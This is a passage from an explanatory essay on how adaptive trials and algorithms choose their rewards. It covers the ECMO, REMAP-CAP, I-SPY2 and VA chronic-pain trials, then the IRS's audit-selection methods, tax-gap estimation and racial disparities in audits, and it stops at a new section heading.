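When to stop a trial depends heavily on what one believes about conventional treatment beforehand. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reanalyses the Michigan data and finds that stopping was sensible only if it had seemed unlikely from the start that ECMO was ineffective. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calculates an ideal stopping rule from a prior in which about 20% of babies survive on conventional treatment. Under this rule, if the true survival rates are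 20% on conventional treatment and 80% on ECMO, the trial typically ends after two babies per treatment.

The Boston trial shows the risk of relying on such a prior. In the hospitals' records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 similar babies had died, but only four of the ten on conventional treatment in the trial did. Care may have improved, and Ware acknowledges that his team had searched the records for groups with high death rates. Berry was right that ECMO saved lives, but probably fewer than the old records suggested.

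A UK trial published in 1996 assigned 93 babies to ECMO and 92 to conventional treatment (*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs*, 2009). *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant* (Elbourne, 2002) combined that trial with three small American ones and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56% (95% interval 39% to 69%). By then ECMO was standard practice for newborns (*The Story of ECMO*, 2024).

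The urn's reward was the recovery of each baby in the trial. It gave no weight to evidence that other doctors would accept, and later trials assigned at least 102 babies to conventional treatment. Nobody can say how many of those assignments a larger Michigan control group would have prevented, because the British would probably have wanted their own trial anyway.

The reward also left out what happened after recovery, because the statisticians added a ball once a baby had breathed without a ventilator for 24 hours. Three of the 11 survivors later died, two of them from conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before starting ECMO. At least four other children had delayed development or mild neurological problems, which either the illness or the treatment could have caused. A rule that waited for these outcomes could not have adapted in time, so they had to be measured in follow-up. Of the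 four trials, only the UK one reported death or disability at one year.

### REMAP-CAP: comparing death with days on a ventilator

The dispute discouraged researchers from using the method. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) reports that they rarely used it for 20 years, then revived it in large "platform" trials, which test several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop treatments while they run.

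REMAP-CAP, a platform for severe pneumonia, has enrolled more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. Its main outcome for COVID-19 patients was the number of days, out of 21, that a patient was free of organ support such as a ventilator. Anyone who died in hospital scored −1. *Evaluating plasma ferritin and suPAR as treatable traits for critically ill patients* explains that this ranked death below surviving with no support-free days. Without the −1, both outcomes would have scored zero.

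REMAP-CAP's cumulative logistic model uses only the order of the scores, so scoring death as −100 instead of −1 would give the same result. The −1 therefore doesn't mean that death is treated as only one day worse than three weeks on a ventilator. The model assumes that a treatment multiplies the odds of beating any given score by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5, and 60% of patients would survive without the treatment. The odds of survival rise from 1.5 to 2.25, so 69% survive with it. If 30% would otherwise have had more than 14 support-free days, 39% now do.

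Every patient's recovery time adds information, so the trial can detect a benefit sooner than if it counted only deaths. But ranking death last doesn't stop faster recovery from outweighing additional deaths. Suppose 30% of patients on drug X die and the survivors all have 10 support-free days. On drug Y, 33% die and the survivors all have 12. If we compare a random patient on each drug, the one on Y has the better score 67% of the time and the one on X 23% of the time, with the rest tied. The model would favour Y, although it leads to three more deaths per 100 patients.

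Drugs that prevent organ failure will usually also prevent deaths, so such conflicts should be uncommon. But a better score does not prove better survival, and the researchers analysed survival separately as a secondary outcome. The score also stops at day 21 and leaves out how well survivors live after they go home.

### I-SPY2: when tumours disappear

I-SPY2 tests drugs that patients with high-risk early breast cancer take before surgery. Survival takes years to measure, so the trial uses pathological complete response as its outcome, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery.

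*Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* describes a trial that sorts patients into eight tumour subtypes and gives 20% of them the control treatment. The others are more likely to get the drugs that have most often produced a complete response in tumours like theirs. A drug "graduates" if it has at least an 85% chance of beating the control in a hypothetical 300-patient trial for at least one of ten tumour groupings.

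This proxy had a biological rationale. Drug treatment before surgery can shrink the main tumour and kill cancer cells that have already spread, according to *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer*. If the visible tumour is gone, the hidden cells may be gone too. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* reports that I-SPY2 later helped to establish complete response as a "strong predictor" of survival without recurrence or other serious events.

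A measure can predict which patients do well without showing which drugs help them. Suppose 40 of 100 patients on the control treatment have a complete response. Over five years, 90% of those 40 and 70% of the other 60 stay free of recurrence, which is 78% overall. A new drug raises the number of complete responses to 60. If the 20 extra responders now do as well as the others, the overall rate rises to 82%. If the drug clears their breast tumours but leaves hidden cancer cells, the rate stays at 78%. Complete response would still predict who stays free of recurrence in that second case, because 83% of responders would, compared with 70% of the other patients.

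I-SPY2's designers limited the damage from such a mistake by using the trial only to identify promising drugs to test in larger trials. Its researchers also keep following patients to track long-term outcomes. A misleading proxy could still send patients to the wrong drug during the trial, or lead researchers to discard a drug that prolongs life without clearing more tumours.

The proxy also does not measure side effects. This mattered more once combinations of four or more drugs produced complete response rates of 60 to 70% in some subtypes, because doctors then wanted drugs that worked as well but were less toxic. The researchers redesigned the trial partly for that reason, and patients in the new version can be assigned to treatments in more than one stage.

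### Rationing therapists' time for veterans in pain

A trial at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is closer to the public systems in Greece and India, because the scarce resource was staff time. Cognitive behavioural therapy can help people live with chronic pain, but half of the VA's facilities had no psychological service for pain. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to let an algorithm decide each week how much of a therapist's time each patient needed.

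It had three options: a 45-minute phone call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded session with the therapist's feedback on the patient's week. The protocol had planned hour-long calls for the first option. Patients also answered questions about their steps, pain, sleep and mood in a short automated call every day.

The planned algorithm was LinUCB, a contextual bandit. For each option, it calculates:

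score = x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x lists the patient's current features, θ holds the weights learned from earlier patients who got that option, and A summarises how much relevant data the algorithm has. The first term predicts the reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty whose size depends on α. Suppose the algorithm predicts a gain of 350 steps a day from a short call, with a bonus of 50, and a gain of 300 from a recorded session, with a bonus of 200. It would choose the recorded session, because its total of 500 is higher than the call's 400.

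### Steps, pain and disability

The 2016 plan rewarded only the daily step count. Piette and colleagues reasoned that steps were an objective measure of physical function and that the therapy was meant to increase them. But the therapists also set each patient a walking goal 10% above the previous week's average, so a patient could walk more to please the therapist while hurting just as much. By the time of the trial, the reward combined steps with how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022).

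Neither version of the reward accounts for therapist time. A recording and a 45-minute call would earn the same reward if they led to the same step count and pain level. Other parts of the design therefore had to serve the protocol's second aim, which was to keep each patient on the least demanding option that worked.

The VA trial's main outcome was the Roland-Morris questionnaire, which scores disability from back pain from 0 to 24 and was separate from the measure the algorithm maximised. If the algorithm had raised step counts without helping patients, the questionnaire scores could have shown this. SAHELI's early trials used listening as both the reward and the trial outcome.

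The trial enrolled 278 veterans with chronic back pain between July 2017 and April 2020. It assigned them to the algorithm's group and the comparison group in a ratio of 1.4 to 1. It offered the comparison group ten 45-minute calls. Neuroscience News reprints the abstract with the main results.

| Outcome | Algorithm's group | Comparison group | Difference or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | | | 0.72 points lower (95% interval 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) |
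| Disability at six months | | | 1.24 points lower (2.48 lower to 0) |
| Meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% | p = 0.01 |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% | p = 0.03 |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% | |

The trial was designed to show that the cheaper programme was not much worse, and it did. The evidence that it was better is weaker, because the difference at three months, the main test, could easily be due to chance. Completion rates are also hard to compare, since listening to a recording takes less effort than keeping a 45-minute appointment.

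Healio quotes the researchers as saying that the programme needed 30% of the clinician time of ten full sessions. That is about 2 hours 15 minutes per patient instead of 7 hours 30 minutes, though the actual saving was probably smaller because many patients in the comparison group missed calls. The abstract reports "less than half" the therapist time, and Piette said that the same staff could treat twice as many people.

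It is much less clear how much of this the algorithm achieved. Its group also got daily check-ins, shorter sessions and recorded feedback, and no third group got these without the algorithm. The protocol included a plan to compare the two groups separately for early and late patients, since only late ones could benefit from what the algorithm had learned. Even an improvement over time would not show that the algorithm beat a simple rule, such as starting everyone on a full call and moving them to recordings if they improve.

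A later VA trial makes the simple alternatives look stronger. RheumNow's *Self-Directed Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2026) summarises the trial, which compared therapy from a clinician with a self-directed programme in 764 veterans. Christensen's *Self-directed cognitive behavioral therapy may help alleviate chronic pain* explains that the self-directed group practised skills on their own and got weekly personalised feedback from a coach. Neither account mentions a learning algorithm. At four months, pain interfered less with the lives of the self-directed group, who scored 5.26 out of 10 compared with 6.23 for the clinician's group (p < 0.001), and the advantage lasted for a year.

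The two trials enrolled different patients, and almost a quarter of those in the second did not complete the four-month assessment. Still, if most people do at least as well with light support, an algorithm for deciding who gets a full call is less useful. It would help most if it could identify the minority who need one, but neither trial tested whether it could.

### Do changing odds help patients?

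Supporters of response-adaptive randomisation argue that researchers owe something to the people in a trial as well as to future patients, so if early results favour one treatment, more of the next patients should get it.

Critics first point to drift, a change in outcomes over the course of a trial. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and survival on either rises from 50% in spring to 70% in summer as doctors learn to treat the disease. The trial gives each drug to 50 people in spring. Drug A happens to look better, so the trial gives A to 80 people and B to 20 in summer. At those survival rates, 81 of 130 people survive on A, or 62%, and 39 of 70 on B, or 56%. Drug A appears better only because a larger share of its patients arrived in summer.

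The standard solution is to compare patients who enrolled at about the same time. REMAP-CAP's model adjusts for two-week periods, according to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*. This works if conditions change in the same way for everyone and each period has enough patients on each treatment. The Michigan trial had only one control patient, so it could not have made this adjustment.

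Unequal groups also make a comparison less precise. If two treatments have similar success rates, a trial split 80 to 20 needs about 313 patients to measure the difference as precisely as an evenly split trial of 200. The uneven trial would give the worse treatment to 63 people instead of 100, which supports the ethical case, but patients elsewhere would have to wait longer for the answer. The tradeoff is better in trials like I-SPY2, which keep a fixed share of patients in the control group and change the odds mainly among several new drugs.

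An adaptive trial can also move patients towards the worse treatment. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of people and another for 50%. After ten patients on each, the worse one is ahead 25% of the time. Trials can reduce this risk by splitting the first patients equally between treatments and keeping a minimum share for each, as the Jordan job-search trial did with its participants.

*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* offers another remedy, which is to include the probability that the treatments are equally good and use it to move the odds of assignment towards 50-50. In his analysis of his first 19 babies, Ware started from a neutral view and put the probability that ECMO was better at 89%, that the treatments were the same at 10%, and that ECMO was worse at 1%. Splitting the 10% equally between the treatments would give the next baby a 94% chance of ECMO. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which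 ignores the 10%, would give about a 99% chance.

Some critics consider odds like these an ethical problem in themselves. Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. If the evidence is strong enough to justify giving nine patients in ten one treatment, it is hard to explain to the tenth why they should get the other. Ware preferred equal odds followed by a complete switch because this avoided a long period in which an occasional baby would get what looked like the worse treatment. Supporters of unequal odds can answer that equal odds give the worse-looking treatment to even more patients until the switch.

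Changing patients' odds of getting each treatment works best when results arrive quickly, conditions are stable and one treatment is much better than the others. It can't help if no treatment works. Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer platform, attracted only two experimental drugs between 2020 and 2024, and neither showed a benefit, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*.

### Protocols, simulations and monitoring boards

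Trial teams write down the outcome, the assignment rule and the stopping conditions before they enrol anyone, so that they can't change the reward after seeing which treatment it favours. The Michigan team fixed its stopping rule in advance, and its statisticians prepared sealed assignments without knowing which code meant ECMO. The VA team also planned limits on its algorithm. For example, an expert panel could require two full therapist sessions if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

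Simulation lets a team test its rule on invented patients before using it on real ones. Before the VA trial, Piette and colleagues estimated that their algorithm would achieve 93% of the usual improvement in physical activity with 44% of the therapist time. A simulation is useful only if the team looks at the right results. The Michigan calculations correctly predicted that the urn would pick the better treatment, but the team would have found the flaw if it had also counted how often the urn left almost nobody in the control group.

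Neither precaution helps with events that nobody foresaw, so many trials also have an independent data monitoring board. Its members see the results as they accumulate, which the doctors treating patients usually don't, and can recommend stopping the trial. This separates the people who want the study to succeed from those who judge whether it is still safe and fair to continue. Ware's team thought its small trial could do without a board, but Ware later wrote that outsiders might have given valuable advice on its design and conduct.

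The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final guidance on adaptive trials, issued in November 2019, accepts that such a board's recommendations may depart from the planned algorithm, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline in June 2025. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says that adaptive designs could speed up drug development and use resources better without lowering standards. It allows response-adaptive randomisation but draws attention to drift and trial integrity.

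Drug companies welcomed common rules for adaptive trials but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than an ordinary one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Berry Consultants, which designs adaptive trials and worked on REMAP-CAP, complained that the draft guideline portrays them as likely to provide less information. The firm has a commercial interest, but it is right that a fair comparison would be between a good adaptive trial and a good conventional one. The extra justification still seems reasonable, because a changing assignment rule can fail in ways that a fixed one can't.

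EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* also includes a request for clearer expectations on testing digital systems, tracking their versions and keeping records that auditors can check. In an adaptive trial, the code carries out part of the protocol, so an unrecorded change to it could alter which treatment the next patient gets.

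## Can a tax agency maximise what it finds and still see the whole population?

Each year, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns both to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole country. Collecting as much as possible favours auditing the people who probably owe the most, but the national estimate also requires information about everyone else.

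The tax gap is the total tax that goes unpaid. It averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of all tax owed, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). Congressional staff use the estimate when they discuss new tax laws, and the IRS uses the audits behind it to decide where to look for errors.

### Why the IRS kept two samples

The IRS has traditionally used separate audits to find unpaid tax and to measure compliance across the whole population. Operational audits target suspicious returns and usually check only a few items. Research audits check almost every line of a random sample of returns. To draw that sample, the IRS groups returns by income and tax credits claimed and selects at random within each group, then weights the results to represent the country. Research audits made up about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns, but they supply the data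 for the tax gap estimate and for the risk formula that helps to choose operational audits.

Research audits are expensive, and many of them fall on honest people. Learning only from operational audits would be cheaper, but it would misrepresent the population. Suppose 1,000 people file returns. The agency's model classes 100 of them as risky, and they owe an average of $5,000 in unpaid tax. The other 900 owe an average of $200. The average across all 1,000 is $680, but an agency that audits only the risky group will find an average of $5,000.

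The agency could use a model to predict what the other 900 owe, but it would have no recent results to check the predictions against. If a new tax dodge spread among them and their average debt tripled to $600, the true average for the whole population would rise to $1,040, but the audits would show no change, so the agency would keep sending its auditors to the old targets.

### One sample for both jobs

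Henderson and colleagues, a team from the IRS and three universities, tried to do both jobs with one sample. They call the problem "optimize-and-estimate". In simplified form, their objective is:

minimise E[Σ (r* − r)] + Var(μ − μ̂)

Here r* is the tax a perfect choice of audits would find, and r is the tax the chosen audits find. The true average underpayment across all taxpayers is μ, and the agency's estimate of it is μ̂. A constraint requires the estimate to be unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

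The formula adds missed dollars to a measure of imprecision, although nobody has decided how many dollars a more precise estimate is worth. In practice, a setting called α controls the balance between the two.

The researchers' method is called Adaptive Bin Sampling. A model first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would produce. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it 500 pieces of information from each return. The agency can audit a few of the returns with the highest predictions automatically. For the rest, the method converts each prediction, r̂, into a score between 0 and 1:

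score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r̂ − κ)))

κ is the prediction for the last return that would make the cut if the agency simply audited the highest ones. Suppose κ is $5,000, and we measure money in thousands of dollars. With α at 1, a return with a prediction of $8,000 scores 0.95 and one with a prediction of $1,000 scores 0.02. With α at 0.1, the scores are 0.57 and 0.40. A high α concentrates audits on the riskiest returns, and a low one brings the sample closer to random.

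The method then groups returns with similar scores. For each audit, it picks a group with probability proportional to the group's average score, then picks a return at random from that group. If the 100 risky returns in the earlier example have an average score of 0.8 and the other 900 have an average of 0.2, about 80 of 100 audits will go to the risky group and 20 to the rest. A risky return has an 80% chance of an audit, and any other return has a 1-in-45 chance.

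Because the agency knows these chances, it can correct for the imbalance by reweighting its results, much as the Greek team did to compare Eva with random testing:

estimate = Σ (w × r / p) / Σ w

The numerator sums over the audited returns, and the denominator sums over all returns. Here r is the unpaid tax found on a return, p is the return's chance of being audited, and w is the number of taxpayers it represents nationally, which is 1 for every return in this example. The 80 audited risky returns count as 80 / 0.8 = 100, and the 20 other audited returns count as 20 × 45 = 900. The estimate is therefore (100 × $5,000 + 900 × $200) / 1,000 = $680, which is the true average.

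As in Greece, a few results from a thinly sampled group can change the estimate a lot. If one of the 20 audits of safer-looking returns finds $20,000 owed, it adds $900 to the estimated average, because that return represents 45 returns. With a higher α and only two audits in that group, it would represent 450 returns and add $9,000. The method therefore has an option to guarantee each group a minimum share of the audits.

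### What the test on past audits found

Henderson and colleagues tested the bandit only on past data, so its choices never led to a real audit. They treated the IRS's random research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it got the results a year later. It chose at random in the first two years. The researchers ran the test 20 times with different subsets of the data.

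| Method | Tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of estimates between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for more tax | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy (always the highest predictions) | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
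| Optimistic (adds a bonus for uncertainty) | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits, estimate from those audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Every other method found more than three times as much tax as random selection. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show which of them finds the most.

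Greedy selection did well here, unlike in the two-clinic example. Henderson and colleagues suggest that some exploration happened by accident because the mix of returns changed from year to year and the model made mistakes. The two years of random audits probably helped too. They warn that greedy selection might explore too little in a larger population. Greedy selection's estimate of the average was also 16% off.

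Optimistic selection kept directing audits to people with high incomes without finding more tax. Its bonus favoured uncertain cases, and the model was least certain about this group because their unpaid tax varies widely. Some of that variation would remain however many of them the IRS audited.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. The typical error in a single run, combining bias and spread, was about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for greedy selection, 15% for random selection, and only about 10% for the greedy rule with some random audits and a model-based estimate. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. They have good reason, because a larger sample reliably shrinks random error but may not reduce bias.

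The new method looks better compared with a small version of the IRS's old arrangement, which targeted most audits and based the estimate only on a separate random sample. The steadier version of the new method found $0.8 million less tax over nine years, a difference within the margin of error, and reduced the spread of the estimates from 37.4% to 24.5%. That spread was still 1.7 times as large as a fully random sample's, so the method would need roughly 2.8 times as many audits to be as precise.

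### What did the IRS adopt?

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of "this and related research" into how it selects audits. The clearest public evidence of a change concerns research audits. Slides from a 2022 conference (Tax Policy Center, 2022) describe an IRS working group that was redesigning those audits. They also describe a test of "active learning", in which a model helps decide which returns would be most informative to audit.

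The IRS had by then started to use machine learning to choose research audits, as GAO describes. It had cut the annual sample from about 14,000 returns to about 4,000 because of falling resources. For 2019 returns, it drew 4,000 in the traditional way and 4,000 with the new models. The new selection had two parts:

- For the first 1,500 returns, the models looked for types of error that were new or that recent research audits had not covered. The IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about such errors and drew at random from each group, so every return had some chance of selection.
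- The other 2,500 were returns on which the models predicted a large change in tax.

This design has the same two aims as the Stanford work, but it uses two samples, while Adaptive Bin Sampling uses one. It is unclear how much of the design came from Henderson and colleagues' study. The IRS drew only the first sample for 2020 returns because of a pandemic backlog, and brought back the second for 2021.

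Smaller samples have left less information about some groups. Research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers, but the new samples have included fewer than 500. Officials told GAO that they might fill such gaps with data from operational audits, which would again mean learning from returns that were not chosen at random.

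The IRS abandoned the traditional method after one year of comparison, before it had evaluated the new one. It did not expect complete results for the 2019 returns until late 2024 or later, whereas the test on past data had assumed a one-year delay. GAO also found that no set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. Officials explained that they still regarded the project as a pilot.

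By August 2025, the IRS had documented how the models worked and how to update them, and had written part of a plan to evaluate the new sampling. But it had paused work on a process for validating the models, citing competing priorities.

### Which errors should count?

A tax agency also has to decide whether to rank returns by the chance of an error or by the dollars it expects an audit to find. Suppose return A has a 90% chance of owing $500, and return B has a 20% chance of owing $20,000. The agency would choose A if it ranked by the chance of an error, but B if it ranked by expected dollars, since an audit of B would find an average of $4,000, compared with $450 for A.

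This choice can change which income groups face audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Emily Black and others that examined this effect using IRS audit data. In Henderson and colleagues' test, the reward was dollars, and the algorithms that found more of them chose people with higher incomes, who tend to have more unpaid tax to find. The greedy and optimistic methods chose more people with incomes above $1 million, as well as more people whose total income was under $200,000 but who reported more than $200,000 on their business or farm forms.

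Elzayn and colleagues studied racial differences in audit rates using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 operational audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each filer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and other filers in two ways. One weighted each return by the filer's probability of being Black, which tends to understate the gap because names and addresses miss some of the differences between groups. The other measured how steeply audit rates rose with that probability, which tends to overstate the gap because a name or neighbourhood can also reflect income. The true figure should lie between the two estimates. They checked this against about 2.5 million tax records that they had matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

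Researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The gap arose under the IRS's existing rules and risk scores, which used neither race nor a bandit algorithm.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers. But this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in the main breakdown. Most of the gap came from differences among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

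To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random research audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. They kept the audit rate the same as the IRS's, 1.45% of claimants, under every rule. Some rules assumed "perfect knowledge" of what each audit would find. The IRS couldn't use these in practice, but they separate the effect of the objective from that of bad predictions.

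| Rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not estimated in this simulation |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All unpaid tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

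The gap reverses when the objective changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. The IRS chose about three-quarters of its EITC audits through a system called the Dependent Database, which looks for overclaimed credits. For example, one person might claim a child who doesn't qualify and get $4,000 too much credit. Another might hide $60,000 of business income, which brings $3,000 too much credit and cuts their tax bill by $12,000. A system that counts only overclaimed credits will rank the first person higher for audit, although the second owes almost four times as much.

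Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. Elzayn and colleagues point to lower marriage rates as one likely reason, because the rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

Ranking by the likelihood of an overclaimed credit instead of its size does not explain the racial gap. The choice of which dollars to count mattered more. Poor data may also have contributed, since the gap was 1.96 percentage points under the actual system but would have been 1.08 with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits. The birth records used to check claims were more often missing the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

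### What do recovered dollars leave out?

Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the IRS should give more weight to all unpaid tax, which in their simulations would find more money and audit fewer Black claimants. But the simulations hold the number of audits fixed, and the average audit would cost much more. Checking an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The change would raise these business returns from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, which would increase the average cost from about $34 to $345.

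With enough staff, this would be worthwhile, since each audit would find about $4,200 more for an extra $310. On the same budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many of these audits and would probably find less in total. A reward based on dollars found per dollar spent could therefore favour the old objective.

Another analysis supports auditing richer people. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the agency's internal accounts and audit records to estimate that an extra $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth by income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. This comparison covers all taxpayers, while the cost figures above cover only EITC claimants.

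The amount of tax that auditors find also leaves out what they miss. The IRS estimates that its research audits detected only about $145 billion of the $278 billion a year that individuals underreported in 2014 to 2016. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems from the usual examiners. A bandit that learned only from the usual examiners' results would undervalue audits of people whose evasion those examiners can't find. Adaptive Bin Sampling would not fix this, because it corrects only for who gets audited.

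#### Honest people who don't reply

The simplest way to include the burden on honest people is to measure the share of audits that lead to no change in tax. The IRS uses this "no-change rate" as its main measure of how well the Dependent Database works. A low rate is supposed to mean that the IRS is leaving honest people alone.

However, the no-change rate counts most people who never reply as cases where the audit found an error. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that between 25% and 36% of the system's audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people, 40 don't reply, and 30 of the other 60 prove that their returns were correct. The official no-change rate is 30%, but the rate among people who replied is 50%.

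The IRS conducts most of these audits by post before it pays the refund, so people who don't answer usually lose the credit. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Low-income taxpayers may also find it harder to reply because they move more often or lack documents. The IRS uses past results to plan future audits, so it could end up choosing more people who are unlikely to answer, whether or not they made a mistake. Officials replied that earlier research did not suggest that many of these people qualified for the credit.

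GAO found other weaknesses in the scoring. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The method for combining warning signs could also give a return a lower score than one with fewer signs. Averaging can cause this, since a return with warnings worth 90 and 50 points would score 70, while a return with only the 90-point warning would score 90.

#### People the IRS doesn't audit

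Audits can also affect how much tax people pay later. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally make taxpayers more compliant afterwards, while audits by post sometimes make them less compliant. Counting only the money from the current return therefore makes cheap postal audits look better than they are.

Audits may bring in more money from other taxpayers than from the people audited. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers from the IRS and the research organisation MITRE, estimates that $1 spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 because other people report their taxes more accurately.

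Plumley and colleagues compared errors found in random audits with how often the IRS had audited similar taxpayers in earlier years. The overall audit rate halved between 2008 and 2014 but fell faster for some groups than others, which helped them estimate its effect. The wide range shows how uncertain the result is, and it depends on ruling out other reasons why people's reporting changed. Earlier studies put the indirect revenue anywhere from 2 to 11 times the direct revenue.

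A bandit that learns from each audit's results could not detect this effect, which appears years later on the returns of people it never selected for audit. Random research audits can help reveal it, as they did in this study. If the IRS gave up its view of the whole population to collect more from each audit, it would lose the evidence it needs to judge whether those audits were the most valuable.

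### What has changed since 2023?

In September 2023, the IRS said it would focus more on high earners, large partnerships and corporations, and promised that audit rates would not rise for people earning less than $400,000. It also planned fewer postal audits of the EITC and some other credits. In 2024, it replaced one of the Dependent Database's scoring models with a newer machine learning model, which chose largely different returns. In the pilot, the IRS measured the revenue from audits as well as the no-change rate. The new model achieved a lower no-change rate, but a high share of its audits still ended without an adequate reply from the taxpayer, so GAO warned that the new model might have some of the same biases as the old one.

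GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate without such cases and check its models for demographic bias. The IRS agreed to all six of the review's recommendations. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* quotes the IRS's deputy commissioner as saying the agency "does not and will not consider race" in selecting or conducting audits. That statement addresses deliberate discrimination, but the 2014 gap arose without any use of race.

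GAO's review also suggests that the IRS had some room to pursue other goals. Officials plan these audits with a tool that can optimise for revenue, the no-change rate, the time taken or the response rate. They told GAO that weighting these measures differently tended to produce similar plans. Considering demographic fairness might therefore cost little revenue, although GAO did not test this.

The IRS increased its audits of high-income people in fiscal year 2024, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025). Staff cuts followed, and by June 2025 the agency had lost more than a quarter of its workforce and 31% of its revenue agents, who carry out the more complex audits. Audits were already rare, covering 0.6% of individual returns from 2014 and 0.2% of those from 2022, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *Federal Income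 Tax Update July 2025* (2025), although the IRS could still audit more of the 2022 returns.

It is also unclear how well the newer models learn from their results. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) said the IRS could use audit results when selecting cases with AI, and called for better ways to evaluate the models. As far as is publicly known, the IRS does not use a bandit to choose operational audits.

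The agency is nevertheless using more AI with fewer people to check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the IRS's research division, which runs the new sampling, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time. GAO found that the IRS had too few skilled staff to support or develop its AI tools and no plan to fill the gaps. The IRS's list of AI uses was incomplete, and 65 of the 126 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research projects.

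## Who gets less when the total is maximised?

The racial gap in US tax audits meant that Black taxpayers bore more of a burden. When the resource is useful, such as a phone call or a test, the concern is who gets less of it. A reward that adds up everyone's results measures the total benefit, but not who receives it.

### Need, benefit and an equal chance

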